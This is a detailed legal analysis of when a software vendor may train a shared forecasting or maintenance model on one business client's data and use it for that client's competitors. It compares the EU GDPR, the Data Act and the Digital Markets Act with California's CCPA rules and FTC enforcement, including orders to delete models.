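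The argument is sound for A's own forecasts, because a vendor that trains a model on A's orders to forecast A's sales is doing A's work. But A has no purpose of its own in improving B's forecasts. The vendor chose to build one model for everyone, and it decides who may use the model and what to charge. It also keeps the model when A leaves, although Article 28(3)(g) requires a processor to delete or return the client's personal data at the end of the service. The comparison with the crash also fails, because the corrected software B receives contains nothing from A's orders. The CNIL counts improving the vendor's own products as reuse for the vendor's own purposes.

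The vendor's case would be stronger if A and B had decided together to pool their orders. Under Article 26, companies that jointly determine the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers, and the vendor could then be the processor for both. But clients of a standard online service usually don't know who else is in the pool. Rival wholesalers that did agree to pool their orders would also need advice on competition law.

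### The vendor's own legal ground

If A agrees and the vendor becomes a controller, the vendor will probably rely on legitimate interests, because asking thousands of café owners for consent would be slow. The EDPB explained how regulators should judge this in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the opinion does not cover the compatibility of purposes. A vendor that satisfies the opinion may therefore still fail the test in Article 6(4).

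The EDPB turns the three conditions for legitimate interests into steps:

1. **The interest.** Besides being lawful, it must be clearly and precisely stated, and real and present. "More accurate weekly forecasts for wholesalers" would probably do, while "future AI products" is too speculative.
2. **Necessity.** There must be no less intrusive way to pursue the interest. The vendor should expect to be asked why it needs individual orders when A could send weekly totals for each district.
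3. **The balance.** In judging what the café owners could reasonably expect, regulators may consider how the vendor got the data and whether the owners have any link with it.

A vendor that would otherwise fail the third step can add measures that reduce the effect on people, such as letting every café owner opt out before training without giving a reason. Measures that the GDPR already requires, such as keeping the data secure, don't count.

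Companies had hoped for firmer answers from the EDPB's opinion. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might", and expected national regulators to diverge.

The vendor can avoid some of these duties if the finished model is anonymous, meaning the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. Regulators judge such claims from the vendor's documentation, and may look at how the vendor limited the personal data in the training set, what it did to prevent extraction, and how well the model withstood attacks. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* warns that documenting this well enough may be extremely difficult or too expensive.

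### If the vendor trained the model unlawfully

Under Opinion 28/2024, the consequences of unlawful training depend on whether personal data remains in the model and who runs it. If personal data remains and the vendor runs the model itself, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful.

The breach can also affect B. When a controller other than the developer uses a model that contains personal data, regulators should ask whether that controller appropriately checked that the developer had not trained the model unlawfully. The check should cover the source of the data and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If B uses the shared model as a controller, its lawyers therefore have a reason to ask how the vendor got A's orders, even though B benefits from them.

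If the vendor makes the model anonymous after the unlawful training and can demonstrate this, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the earlier breach should not affect that use. Training first and anonymising later is still risky, because regulators can act against the training itself. They can fine the vendor and, in serious cases, order it to erase the training data or the model. The vendor could also lose the use of the model if it cannot prove that nobody can extract personal data from it.

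### Is removing names enough?

Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes, and someone usually keeps the key that links each code to a person. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) decided in EDPS v SRB for whom such data is still personal.

The dispute in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) followed the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, and collected their comments. It replaced their names with random codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes back to people, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. Some shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had not told them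 that Deloitte would get their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower court sided with the SRB in 2023, and the CJEU overturned that judgment.

The CJEU made three points that matter for vendors:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Coded data is not always personal data for the company that receives it. It depends on whether that company has reasonable means of finding out who the people are.
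- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the original controller knows when it collects the data. The SRB knew who had written each comment, so it did not matter for this duty whether Deloitte could find out.

The court applied a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way the GDPR does, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls the court's approach relative because the same data can be personal for one company and not for another.

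If A replaced its customers' names with codes before uploading the orders, and kept the key, the vendor might be in Deloitte's position. But a vendor of online software normally stores the whole order book for A, including names. If it makes a coded copy for its own training, it can match every code to a customer, so the copy remains personal data. Even deleting the names may not prevent identification, because a delivery address usually identifies the café, and an unusual order every Friday may too. A knows who its customers are, so it has to tell them about the vendor even if the vendor can't identify them.

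B may be better able than the vendor to recognise A's customers, because its drivers visit the same streets and its salespeople know which café by the ferry terminal sells forty cases of water on a hot day. Under Opinion 28/2024, the test of anonymity covers the means that the controller "or another person" is reasonably likely to use. So a vendor that shares a model among competitors should test whether someone with a competitor's knowledge of the market could identify customers from it.

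### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but its changes to the GDPR are still proposals.

Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* reported that the Commission wanted to add three sentences to the definition of personal data. In substance, information would not be personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another company could, or if the first company might later pass the information to someone who could. A new Article 88c would also have recognised developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the company would still have had to pass the necessity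 and balancing tests, and people would have had an unconditional right to object.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition in a joint opinion of February 2026. According to the law firm Legance (2026), they found that it contradicted the case law and would considerably narrow the concept of personal data. They also saw no need for the article on AI, as *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports, and asked for clearer rules on the right to object if lawmakers kept it. This is consistent with the EDPB's earlier Opinion 28/2024, which already lets developers rely on legitimate interests. By contrast, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) called for restoring the Commission's definition and complained that regulators had made the GDPR into a "law of everything".

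The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, kept the existing definition but changed their minds about AI. In April 2026 a Council draft rejected the AI article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the matter as settled. Six months later, the article was back. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes its main points:

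- A company may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, under a new Article 88bis. The balancing test remains.
- People keep their existing right to object under Article 21, whatever legal ground the company uses.
- Sensitive data, such as health data, may be in the training set only incidentally. A company that finds any must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs.
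- Coded data is not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people. It becomes personal again if that party passes it to someone who can, and processors always remain subject to the GDPR.

Privacy campaigners strongly oppose the article, including noyb, the group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" that would automatically make using personal data for AI lawful. That seems overstated if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test remains. But noyb is right that the safeguards add little, because the rights and duties they refer to already apply. The right to object is also weaker than in the Commission's version. Under Article 21, people have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can continue processing their data if it shows compelling grounds.

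*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, criticises the drafting of the proposals, including their failure to define the "operation" of AI. A vendor could argue that almost anything it does with client data after release counts as operation.

The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), Ströbele Romero reported that the camps were still far apart in October. On 19 November, a coalition that includes the French human rights league urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). After its vote, the Parliament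 must still negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission.

The Council's version would change less for the wholesalers' vendor than the debate over it suggests. It would confirm a legal ground that the EDPB already accepts, but that ground does not release the vendor from A's instructions. The vendor also could not use the exception for coded data, because it stores A's orders as a processor. If another company received the coded orders and passed them to B, the data would become personal again as soon as B could recognise the cafés.

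### What this law does for A

The compatibility and balancing tests both protect individuals, in this case the café owners and A's staff. Neither test covers harm to A's own business.

As the controller, A may refuse to let the vendor reuse personal data. It may do so for any reason, including that it doesn't want to help B. The vendor also needs A's permission to anonymise the data, because anonymising personal data is itself a use of it. If A is a big enough client to negotiate, it can therefore insist on terms in return for agreeing, for example that the vendor keep A's prices out of the shared model.

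Once A has agreed and the vendor has made the orders truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to them, even though they still describe A's business. Whether the vendor may use them to improve B's forecasts then depends on the contract and the EU's separate rules for business data.

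## California's service-provider rule and the Federal Trade Commission

If A, B and their vendor were all in California, the vendor could use A's orders to improve its service without asking A. Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, allow this. The Act covers companies that are fairly large or trade heavily in personal information. Since 2023 it has fully protected people who deal with such a company on behalf of their own business, as the café owners do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can also act against vendors anywhere in the country that break their promises about data.

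### What a service provider may do

The Act's "business" and "service provider" roughly match the GDPR's controller and processor, and the Act requires a written contract between them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), whose current version took effect on 1 January 2026, list what the contract must contain.

The contract must name the specific purposes for which the vendor may use the information, and a general reference to the whole contract is too vague. Slack's fourth purpose, anything else the main agreement provides for, would therefore need a more specific description somewhere. If the contract falls short, the vendor does not count as a service provider, and the law may treat A as having sold its customers' details. The café owners would then have a right to opt out.

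Section 7050(a)(3) lets the vendor use the information internally to build or improve the services it is providing to A, as far as this is reasonably necessary and proportionate. The contract need not mention this use. But the vendor may not use the information "to perform services on behalf of another person", and "person" here includes companies such as B.

The agency gives two illustrations:

- An email-marketing provider sends emails for a client to the client's list of customers. It may analyse how those customers respond, improve its service and offer the improved service to everyone. It may not use the list to send emails for another client.
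- A shipping provider delivers parcels for several clients. It may use their customers' addresses, and its experience of delivering there, to spot faulty addresses and so improve its deliveries. It may not compile one client's addresses to send advertisements for another, or sell addresses to data brokers.

If the provider learns from A's newsletter that café owners read their email at six in the morning, it can start sending B's newsletter at six, but it can't send B's newsletter to the café owners on A's mailing list.

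A's contract must also forbid the vendor to combine A's personal information with information from other sources, unless the regulations expressly permit it. A pooled training set is such a combination. Section 7050(a)(3) does not mention combining, but the shipping provider learns from the addresses of several clients, so the agency seems to accept some pooling. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2023) explained that it reworded the permissions in the 2023 version partly because companies were confused about when they could combine information.

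Under the GDPR, the vendor needs A's authorisation before training on the data, while in California it may train if the contract is silent. A can try to negotiate a ban on training, but a client on standard terms will rarely get one. California's limit applies later, when the vendor uses the information for somebody else. A cannot waive that limit, because the contract has to confine the vendor to its direct relationship with A.

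### Is a trained model an improved service?

The illustrations don't cover the forecasting vendor's practice of training a model on A's orders, including details of A's customers, and then running that model for B.

On one reading, the weights are an improved service. The email provider learns from one client's customers that six o'clock works best, and a model learns the same sort of thing in more detail. It should not matter whether the lesson is stored in an employee's memory, a scheduling rule or model weights. Training takes place on the vendor's own systems, which fits the idea of internal use, and B never receives A's order book. Even on this reading, the permission covers only services that the vendor provides to A, so the vendor can't use A's orders to build a product that A doesn't buy.

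On the other reading, the weights are A's information in a different form, and the vendor uses that information for B whenever it runs the model for B. An amendment to the Act, AB 1008, supports this reading by stating that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The amendment took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2025). If the assistant can give B's staff a café owner's phone number, the model contains that number, and running the model for B looks a lot like using A's mailing list for B.

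The agency's 2023 reasons also favour the second reading. A draft of the rules would have required contracts to ban the use of personal information "in the servicing of a different business". The agency deleted those words as unnecessary, because contracts already had to ban any use outside the direct relationship between vendor and client. It evidently regarded work for another client as outside that relationship.

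For many models the two readings lead to the same result. Suppose the vendor removes names and phone numbers and trains a model that forecasts soft-drink sales for a district with two hundred cafés. The model can't output anything about a particular café owner, so the vendor may offer B the improved service under either reading. Neither reading allows an assistant that outputs A's customer records, because the vendor would be giving B part of A's list.

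The readings give different answers when the model uses what it learned about one person without revealing it. Suppose the vendor gives B's salespeople a weekly ranking of cafés that might change supplier. B collected the cafés' names by walking down the street and entered them itself. The model ranks the café by the ferry terminal first because its owner has been ordering less from A since March. The vendor is using A's records about a particular customer to help B win that customer, which the agency forbids the email provider to do. The second reading is therefore more convincing here, although a vendor could call this a better ranking feature because no name or number leaves A's files.

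No regulator or court appears to have chosen between the readings. Courts have few chances to do so, because people can sue under the Act only over certain data breaches, and the agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rest. The agency has come closest in a staff memo supporting AB 1008. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) argued that personal information in an AI system had always counted as personal information, so people could ask to see, correct or delete it. Mahoney did not discuss whether a provider may run such a system for another client.

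In a joint letter seeking a veto of the bill, industry groups including the technology trade association CCIA (2024) called it inaccurate and misleading to treat an AI system as a format for personal information, like a video tape or a compressed file. They also objected that the bill did not define AI systems. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, also found ambiguities in the bill and described the underlying question as technically and legally unsettled.

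The lack of a definition of "artificial intelligence" is still a problem, and the California Privacy Protection Agency deleted its own proposed definition from its next set of regulations. The word "capable" is also unclear, since a model might reveal a phone number only to an attacker who prompts it thousands of times. Europe's regulators ask whether the likelihood of extraction is insignificant, but California has no comparable threshold.

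### What A can find out and what it can't protect

California requires the contract to let A take reasonable steps to make sure the vendor uses the information properly. These may include automated scans of the vendor's system and an audit at least once a year. A must also be able to stop unauthorised use and have it put right. If A has to do a formal risk assessment of its own data use, the vendor must give it all the facts it needs and may not misrepresent them. A could therefore ask whether its order notes went into the shared model and what the vendor did to test for memorised text.

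A has a reason to use these rights, because a company that never enforces its contract or tests its vendor's systems might lose the defence that it had no reason to suspect a violation. A small wholesaler is unlikely to audit a large software company, but it can at least send the questions.

These rules protect only personal information, which the Act defines as information about a particular person or household. They protect A's customer list, one of its most valuable secrets, well as long as it names people. They don't cover A's margins, purchase costs or June promotion, so the vendor could train a model on that data and use the model to serve B without breaching section 7050, though it might breach its contract with A.

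### What FTC staff told AI vendors in 2024

The FTC enforces a law that bans deceptive practices, unfair practices and unfair methods of competition. A company deceives customers if it misleads them about something that affects their choices, whether by a false statement or an omission. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to customers or competition don't outweigh the harm. A vendor that trains on client data and says so clearly is hard to accuse of deception, so the FTC would have to show unfairness.

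In January and February 2024, FTC staff published two posts on how this law applies to AI companies. The first, which Mintz's *FTC Warns AI Companies to Honor Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments* (2024) dates to 9 January, covered companies that train models and sell access to them, for example to shops, hotels and banks that want a customer-service chatbot. Staff warned that these companies always want more data, which can conflict with their duty to protect what clients give them.

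The post notes that the clients have business secrets of their own. A seller of models might take a client's competitively significant data, and might also infer facts such as the client's size and exact growth from how it uses the service. The forecasting vendor could make such inferences about A without training a model, by counting the order lines A uploads every evening.

Staff set out several ways in which such a vendor could break the law:

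- It promises not to train on client data and then does so, directly or through a workaround. A vendor that kept A's orders out of training but used the assistant's summaries of them would be taking this risk.
- It breaks a promise that appears only in an advertisement or on an online marketplace. The promise counts wherever the vendor made it.
- It leaves out a fact that would affect whether customers buy, such as how it uses their data.
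- It hides a disclosure behind links, in legal language or in small print.

Staff added that a vendor that appropriates its business clients' competitively significant information may be using an unfair method of competition. That theory would protect A's margin, which neither the GDPR nor California's rule covers. It is separate from the antitrust law on pooling competitors' data, which the US government has used against RealPage, a seller of rent-pricing software.

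The second post dealt with companies that collect data under one promise and then change their terms. FTC staff wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and to tell them only through a quiet, retroactive amendment. They cited the FTC's 2004 charge that Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, changed its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data with other companies, without telling customers or getting their consent. They also cited a similar 2023 allegation against a genetic-testing company. Staff added that customers may find it hard to switch services after a company has broken its promise.

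Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) interprets the February post as requiring consent for retroactive changes. Atlassian gave months of notice of its August 2026 policy, so the change was not surreptitious. But the policy reversed an earlier promise about conversations with Atlassian's AI features. If the company used conversations from before the change, a client could argue under this reading that notice was not enough. The argument is strongest for clients on the cheaper plans, who cannot switch this use off.

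The January post expressly includes small businesses and corporate users among those whose privacy is at risk, although the February post is about consumers and a court might expect a company with lawyers to read its contracts. The FTC has also acted for customers of a business service. In August 2026, it finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 in total (FTC, 2026). The FTC had accused the firms of deceiving customers who bought "Active Listening", a marketing service that the firms advertised as using AI.

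### Orders to delete models

The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as training data, because neither fining a vendor nor deleting the training set removes A's data from a model.

The best-known case concerns Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos and videos. The company claimed that it would not use face recognition on users' pictures unless they turned the feature on, but this was true only for users in some places. The order that the FTC finalised in May 2021 required Everalbum to get express consent before using face recognition and to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the company also had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. Everalbum settled, so no court ruled on whether the FTC could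 impose this.

Lawyers noticed the precedent immediately, and Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues concluded in *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI* that regulators would be willing to order companies to delete a model. Later orders, including those against the doorbell-camera maker Ring and the antivirus company Avast, also required this kind of deletion. Both companies appear with Everalbum in FTC (2025), a summary of the agency's AI work published in the last days of the Biden administration.

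If the forecasting vendor had deceived only A, deleting the shared model would still leave the other forty-nine wholesalers without forecasts until the vendor trained a new model without A's orders. That makes deletion an expensive remedy, which should deter vendors from deceiving clients but also gives the FTC a reason to hesitate before ordering it. The vendor could reduce the damage by recording which clients' data went into each model.

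### Is this still FTC policy?

The 2024 statements were blog posts in which FTC staff explained their interpretation of a law that remains in force. The commissioners did not vote on the posts as rules, so the posts were never binding policy.

The FTC's leadership changed in 2025, and the agency has since removed much of its earlier guidance. Gizmodo reported that it deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025, most of them from the tenure of the previous chair, Lina Khan, and removed more posts on AI later that year. Under Khan, the FTC had used its business blog aggressively to push the law forward, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). The two posts on client data were still on the agency's website in mid-2026, but little can be inferred from that. The FTC's main new statement on AI, proposed in July 2026, instead addresses companies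 that alter their models' outputs to comply with state laws.

In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match. It alleged that OkCupid had given three million users' photos to Clarifai, a company developing image recognition, against its own privacy policy and without letting users opt out. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) quoted the agency's consumer-protection director as saying, "The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make." ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes the case as traditional deception law, with no new theory about AI. A vendor that trains on A's orders after promising not to therefore still risks a federal case.

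The FTC is much less certain to require the deletion of models. PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026) reported that OkCupid paid no fine and that its settlement did not directly address the photos Clarifai already had. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Millions of OkCupid photos fed into AI models prior to FTC intervention* reported that Clarifai had certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, but the report gives little detail. On the day the settlement became public, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people viewed the deletion of data and algorithms as "more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) took this as a sign that the agency might abandon the remedy.

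Under the government's AI Action Plan, the FTC is also to review its past orders and try to change those that unduly burden AI innovation. It has already set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, according to Hogan Lovells. That case did not involve training data, but a company ordered to delete a model could now ask for its order to be set aside too.

The FTC has continued to limit what a vendor may do with its clients' data in at least one case. It accused Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, of failing to protect pupils' data. Akin's *FTC's Illuminate Education Order Serves As A Data Deletion Reminder* (2025) described the order that the agency proposed in December 2025. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the final order bars the company from collecting, using or keeping pupils' information unless this is reasonably necessary for its contracts with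 clients or a client requests it. This restriction is close to the GDPR's rule for processors, but it binds only one company. Like the California regulations, it does not settle whether training a shared model is necessary to serve the client whose data the vendor uses.

The January post's point about competition may have better prospects than model deletion. In September 2026, Meador outlined an ambitious plan for using the FTC's rarely invoked power over unfair methods of competition, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*. The agency does not appear to have used that power against a vendor for training on its clients' trade secrets. Until it does, A's best protection for its prices and plans in the United States is a specific promise from the vendor, preferably in the contract.

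## EU rules on business data: the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act

Wholesaler A's stock levels, sales figures, purchase prices and June promotion are not personal data, so the GDPR does not prevent B from receiving them. Sensors on a factory production line record similar secrets, such as how fast the line runs and when it stops.

Two newer EU laws apply to business data. The *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since 12 September 2025, limits what the makers of connected machines may do with the data those machines produce. It also makes some unfair data clauses in contracts between businesses non-binding. The *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, bars the largest online platforms from using their business clients' data to compete with those clients.

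### Who the Data Act covers

Article 4 of the Data Act covers connected products, such as vehicles, farm machines and medical devices. A product is connected if it collects data about its own use or surroundings and can send it elsewhere. Servers and other equipment that mainly handle data for other people do not count. Article 4 also covers "related services", meaning software that the product needs for one of its functions, or that someone connects later to add or change functions.

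The owner or renter of the product is the "user". The company that may use and share the data, usually the manufacturer, is the "data holder". Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* reports that critics find this definition circular, because a company is a data holder if it has the right or obligation to use or share the data. Most manufacturers with fewer than 50 staff are exempt.

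A's forecasting vendor is normally outside Article 4, because A's staff enter the orders and no connected product generates them. The preamble also excludes services that don't affect how a product works, and mentions analytics as a possible example. If the vendor added a feature that adjusted the thermostats in A's cold store to match expected sales, that feature would be a related service. Article 4 would then cover the temperature readings but not the orders.

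Article 13, on unfair clauses, applies to any data that one business uses under a contract with another. It therefore covers the forecasting vendor.

### A maintenance model for two rival factories

Suppose two rival bottlers, C and D, fill cans for the same supermarkets on the same make of machine. Sensors send data on each machine's vibration, temperature, speed and stoppages to the manufacturer, which wants to train a model to warn clients before a bearing fails. It wants to use both factories' data because neither has had enough breakdowns to train the model alone.

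Under Article 4(13), the manufacturer may use non-personal data only under a contract with each bottler. The preamble lists improving a product and developing new ones as purposes such a contract can include, so a maintenance model qualifies. The contract should state the purpose openly, and the manufacturer should get C's informed agreement before changing it.

Under the same paragraph, even a manufacturer with a contract may not use the data to derive insights about the user's economic situation, assets, production methods or use of the product "in any other manner that could undermine" the user's commercial position. The wording is awkward, but the more sensible reading is that the ban covers insights that could harm C in its own market. A strict reader could take the first part as a flat ban, but then the manufacturer couldn't even tell C that the bearing in C's filling machine was wearing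 out, because the machine is one of C's assets.

On that reading, the manufacturer can send the warnings. If C's bearings fail after a certain pattern of vibration, and D gets a warning when its machine shows the same pattern, D learns nothing about C's business.

Running hours are more sensitive. If C's machine fills 30,000 cans an hour for 14 hours a day, five days a week, C makes 2.1 million cans a week. If the hours fall to 10 a day, output falls to 1.5 million, and C has probably lost a contract. The manufacturer is not allowed to use this knowledge against C, for example when negotiating the price of a second machine. The preamble gives the similar example of a company using its knowledge of a farm's performance to bargain over the farm's produce.

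Article 4(14) also stops the manufacturer from giving C's product data to third parties such as D, except to fulfil its contract with C. How this applies to averages is less clear. Under the preamble, a contract may let the manufacturer share derived data if nobody can work out from it what a particular machine transmitted. An average of only C's and D's running hours would fail, because D could use its own figure to work out C's. An average over 200 factories would normally pass but could still cause harm. According to the preamble, even aggregate databases of expected harvests can hurt farmers indirectly.

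Production methods are the hardest part. Suppose C has found a sequence of speeds that lets it switch from cola to juice in 20 minutes instead of 50, and the model learns that this sequence also reduces wear. If the model recommends the same speeds to D, D gets C's method as maintenance advice. Even if nobody at the manufacturer looked at C's readings, the manufacturer has used them to derive an insight that helps C's rival, which probably breaches Article 4(13). The manufacturer could reduce the risk by training the model on vibration, temperature and hours since the last service, and leaving out speed settings and dates.

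C probably cannot waive this protection by contract. Under Article 7(2), a contract term that reduces a user's rights under this part of the law does not bind the user. Article 5(6) also protects outside companies that receive machine data at a user's request, but it expressly lets them permit the manufacturer to derive such insights about them. Article 4(13), which protects users, has no such exception.

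C can also ask the manufacturer to send its data to an independent maintenance firm. That firm may use the data only for purposes it has agreed with C, so the Data Act can also apply to a software vendor that receives data this way. If the firm trains a shared model without permission, Article 11 may allow C to make the firm erase the data and, in serious cases, stop selling services based on that data. This resembles US orders to delete models. Article 11 gives C no such remedy against the manufacturer, although national authorities can penalise the manufacturer.

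### When a vendor's data clause is unfair

Suppose A's forecasting vendor has terms that let it use A's orders to improve every client's forecasts. Article 4 of the Data Act does not protect A against the vendor, so A would have to use Article 13.

Article 13 protects A only if A tried to change the clause. It covers only terms that one business imposes on another, meaning that the other could not influence the wording "despite an attempt to negotiate it". A business whose manager clicks "accept" without objecting gets no protection. An email asking the vendor to delete the clause might be enough, and in a dispute the vendor has to prove that it did not impose the clause. That would be hard for a vendor that, like Atlassian, does not accept clients' own versions of its data-processing agreement.

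The clause must also depart grossly from good commercial practice. The law lists some clauses that are always unfair and others that courts should presume to be unfair unless the vendor shows otherwise. *Unfair contractual terms*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, calls these lists a blacklist and a greylist. The greylist includes clauses that let a vendor use a client's data in ways that significantly harm the client's legitimate interests, particularly when the data is commercially sensitive or contains trade secrets.

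A's orders are commercially sensitive, so the dispute would be about harm to A. A forecast that reveals A's June promotion to B would harm A significantly. If B only learns that soft-drink sales double in the first hot week, the vendor can argue that A benefits from B's orders in the same way.

Another defence for the vendor is that Article 13 does not apply to terms that define the main subject of the contract, or to whether the price is adequate "as against the data supplied in exchange". A vendor that offers a cheaper plan in return for training data could argue that the data is part of the price. Atlassian could try this argument, because only clients on its most expensive plan can withhold their metadata. The argument would be weaker for a vendor that charges everyone the full price and puts the permission in an annex.

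According to Hannes Snellman's *Unfair contractual terms related to data access and use between enterprises*, Article 13 of the Data Act applies to contracts concluded after 12 September 2025. Older contracts come under it from September 2027 if they have no end date or run until at least January 2034.

If A wins, the clause no longer binds A, but the rest of the contract does. The vendor then loses its contractual permission to train on A's orders, though Article 13 does not require the vendor to retrain a model already trained on them.

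The Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law and would also amend the GDPR, would change little of this. Greenberg Traurig found that the Council's summer 2026 compromise text kept the requirement for a contract with the user and the limit on passing data to third parties. A 2026 note from the Council of the EU shows that governments were more concerned with Article 4(8), which covers when a manufacturer may withhold data from users to protect its trade secrets. The compromise text would make withholding easier. It would also confirm that cloud providers may charge proportionate penalties when a client leaves a fixed-term contract early, so a client that dislikes its vendor's data terms might have to pay to leave.

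### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon sells its own goods and also runs a marketplace for independent sellers. As the operator, it can see what each seller sells and in what quantities. A lemonade seller's sales data might therefore help Amazon decide which lemonade to stock.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Amazon's use of marketplace sellers' non-public data in July 2019. In November 2020 it reached the preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in France and Germany and that its use of the data distorted competition. The case ended in December 2022, when Amazon's commitments became legally binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data*, 2022).

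Amazon committed not to use non-public data from marketplace sellers for its own retail business. The commitment covers both individual and aggregate data, including sales and delivery data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amazon commitments addressing allegation of non-public data usage by EU Commission*. The same settlement resolved a parallel investigation into how Amazon chose which seller's offer to display most prominently, as SCL's *European Commission accepts commitments by Amazon* (2022) explains. The Commission closed the case without a final finding that Amazon had broken the law.

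Sellers have also gone to court in Britain, where Amazon faces a £2.7 billion class action. Law360's *Amazon Can Seek Seller Evidence In £2.7B Data Misuse Claim* reported that a tribunal had let Amazon approach sellers for evidence, on condition that it tells them refusing will not jeopardise their business relationship with it. The condition shows how much sellers depend on Amazon.

### The gatekeeper rule

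The EU had adopted the DMA three months before Amazon's commitments became binding. Article 6(2) turns a similar promise into a general rule for "gatekeepers", the companies that the Commission designates because many businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- It has had an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the same platform service in at least three EU countries.
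- That service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
- It has had that many users in each of the last three years.

The Commission can also designate a company below these thresholds after an investigation.

Under Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper may not use its business users' non-public data "in competition with" them. The ban covers data from those businesses' customers, facts the gatekeeper infers from their activity, and aggregated data. The Commission does not appear to have brought a case under this article so far.

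The rule will soon reach cloud computing. In December 2026, the Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as the first cloud gatekeepers, for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure respectively (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). Gatekeepers have six months to comply after designation. Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, reported that Amazon would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft had criticised regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power.

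Suppose the forecasting vendor runs its service on AWS, so A's orders are on Amazon's computers. The vendor is a business user of AWS, and A is the vendor's customer. Once the rule applies, Amazon may not train a competing forecasting product on those orders. The rule does not stop the vendor from using A's orders to improve B's forecasts.

### A vendor that competes and a vendor that serves a competitor

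Whether Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act bans a use of data depends on who the competitor is. If seller A sells lemonade through Amazon's marketplace, Amazon may not use A's sales figures to choose which lemonade to sell itself. Now suppose Amazon offers sellers a forecasting tool and trains it on the sales of both A and a rival seller, B. The tool helps B sell more lemonade, but Amazon is not using the data to sell its own, so the ban probably doesn't cover this use.

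A vendor that competes with its client gains directly when the client loses a sale, while a vendor that serves both A and B wants to keep both, which is a reason to treat the two situations differently. A ban on all learning across clients would also rule out useful services. But A's loss is the same whether the café goes to B or to the vendor.

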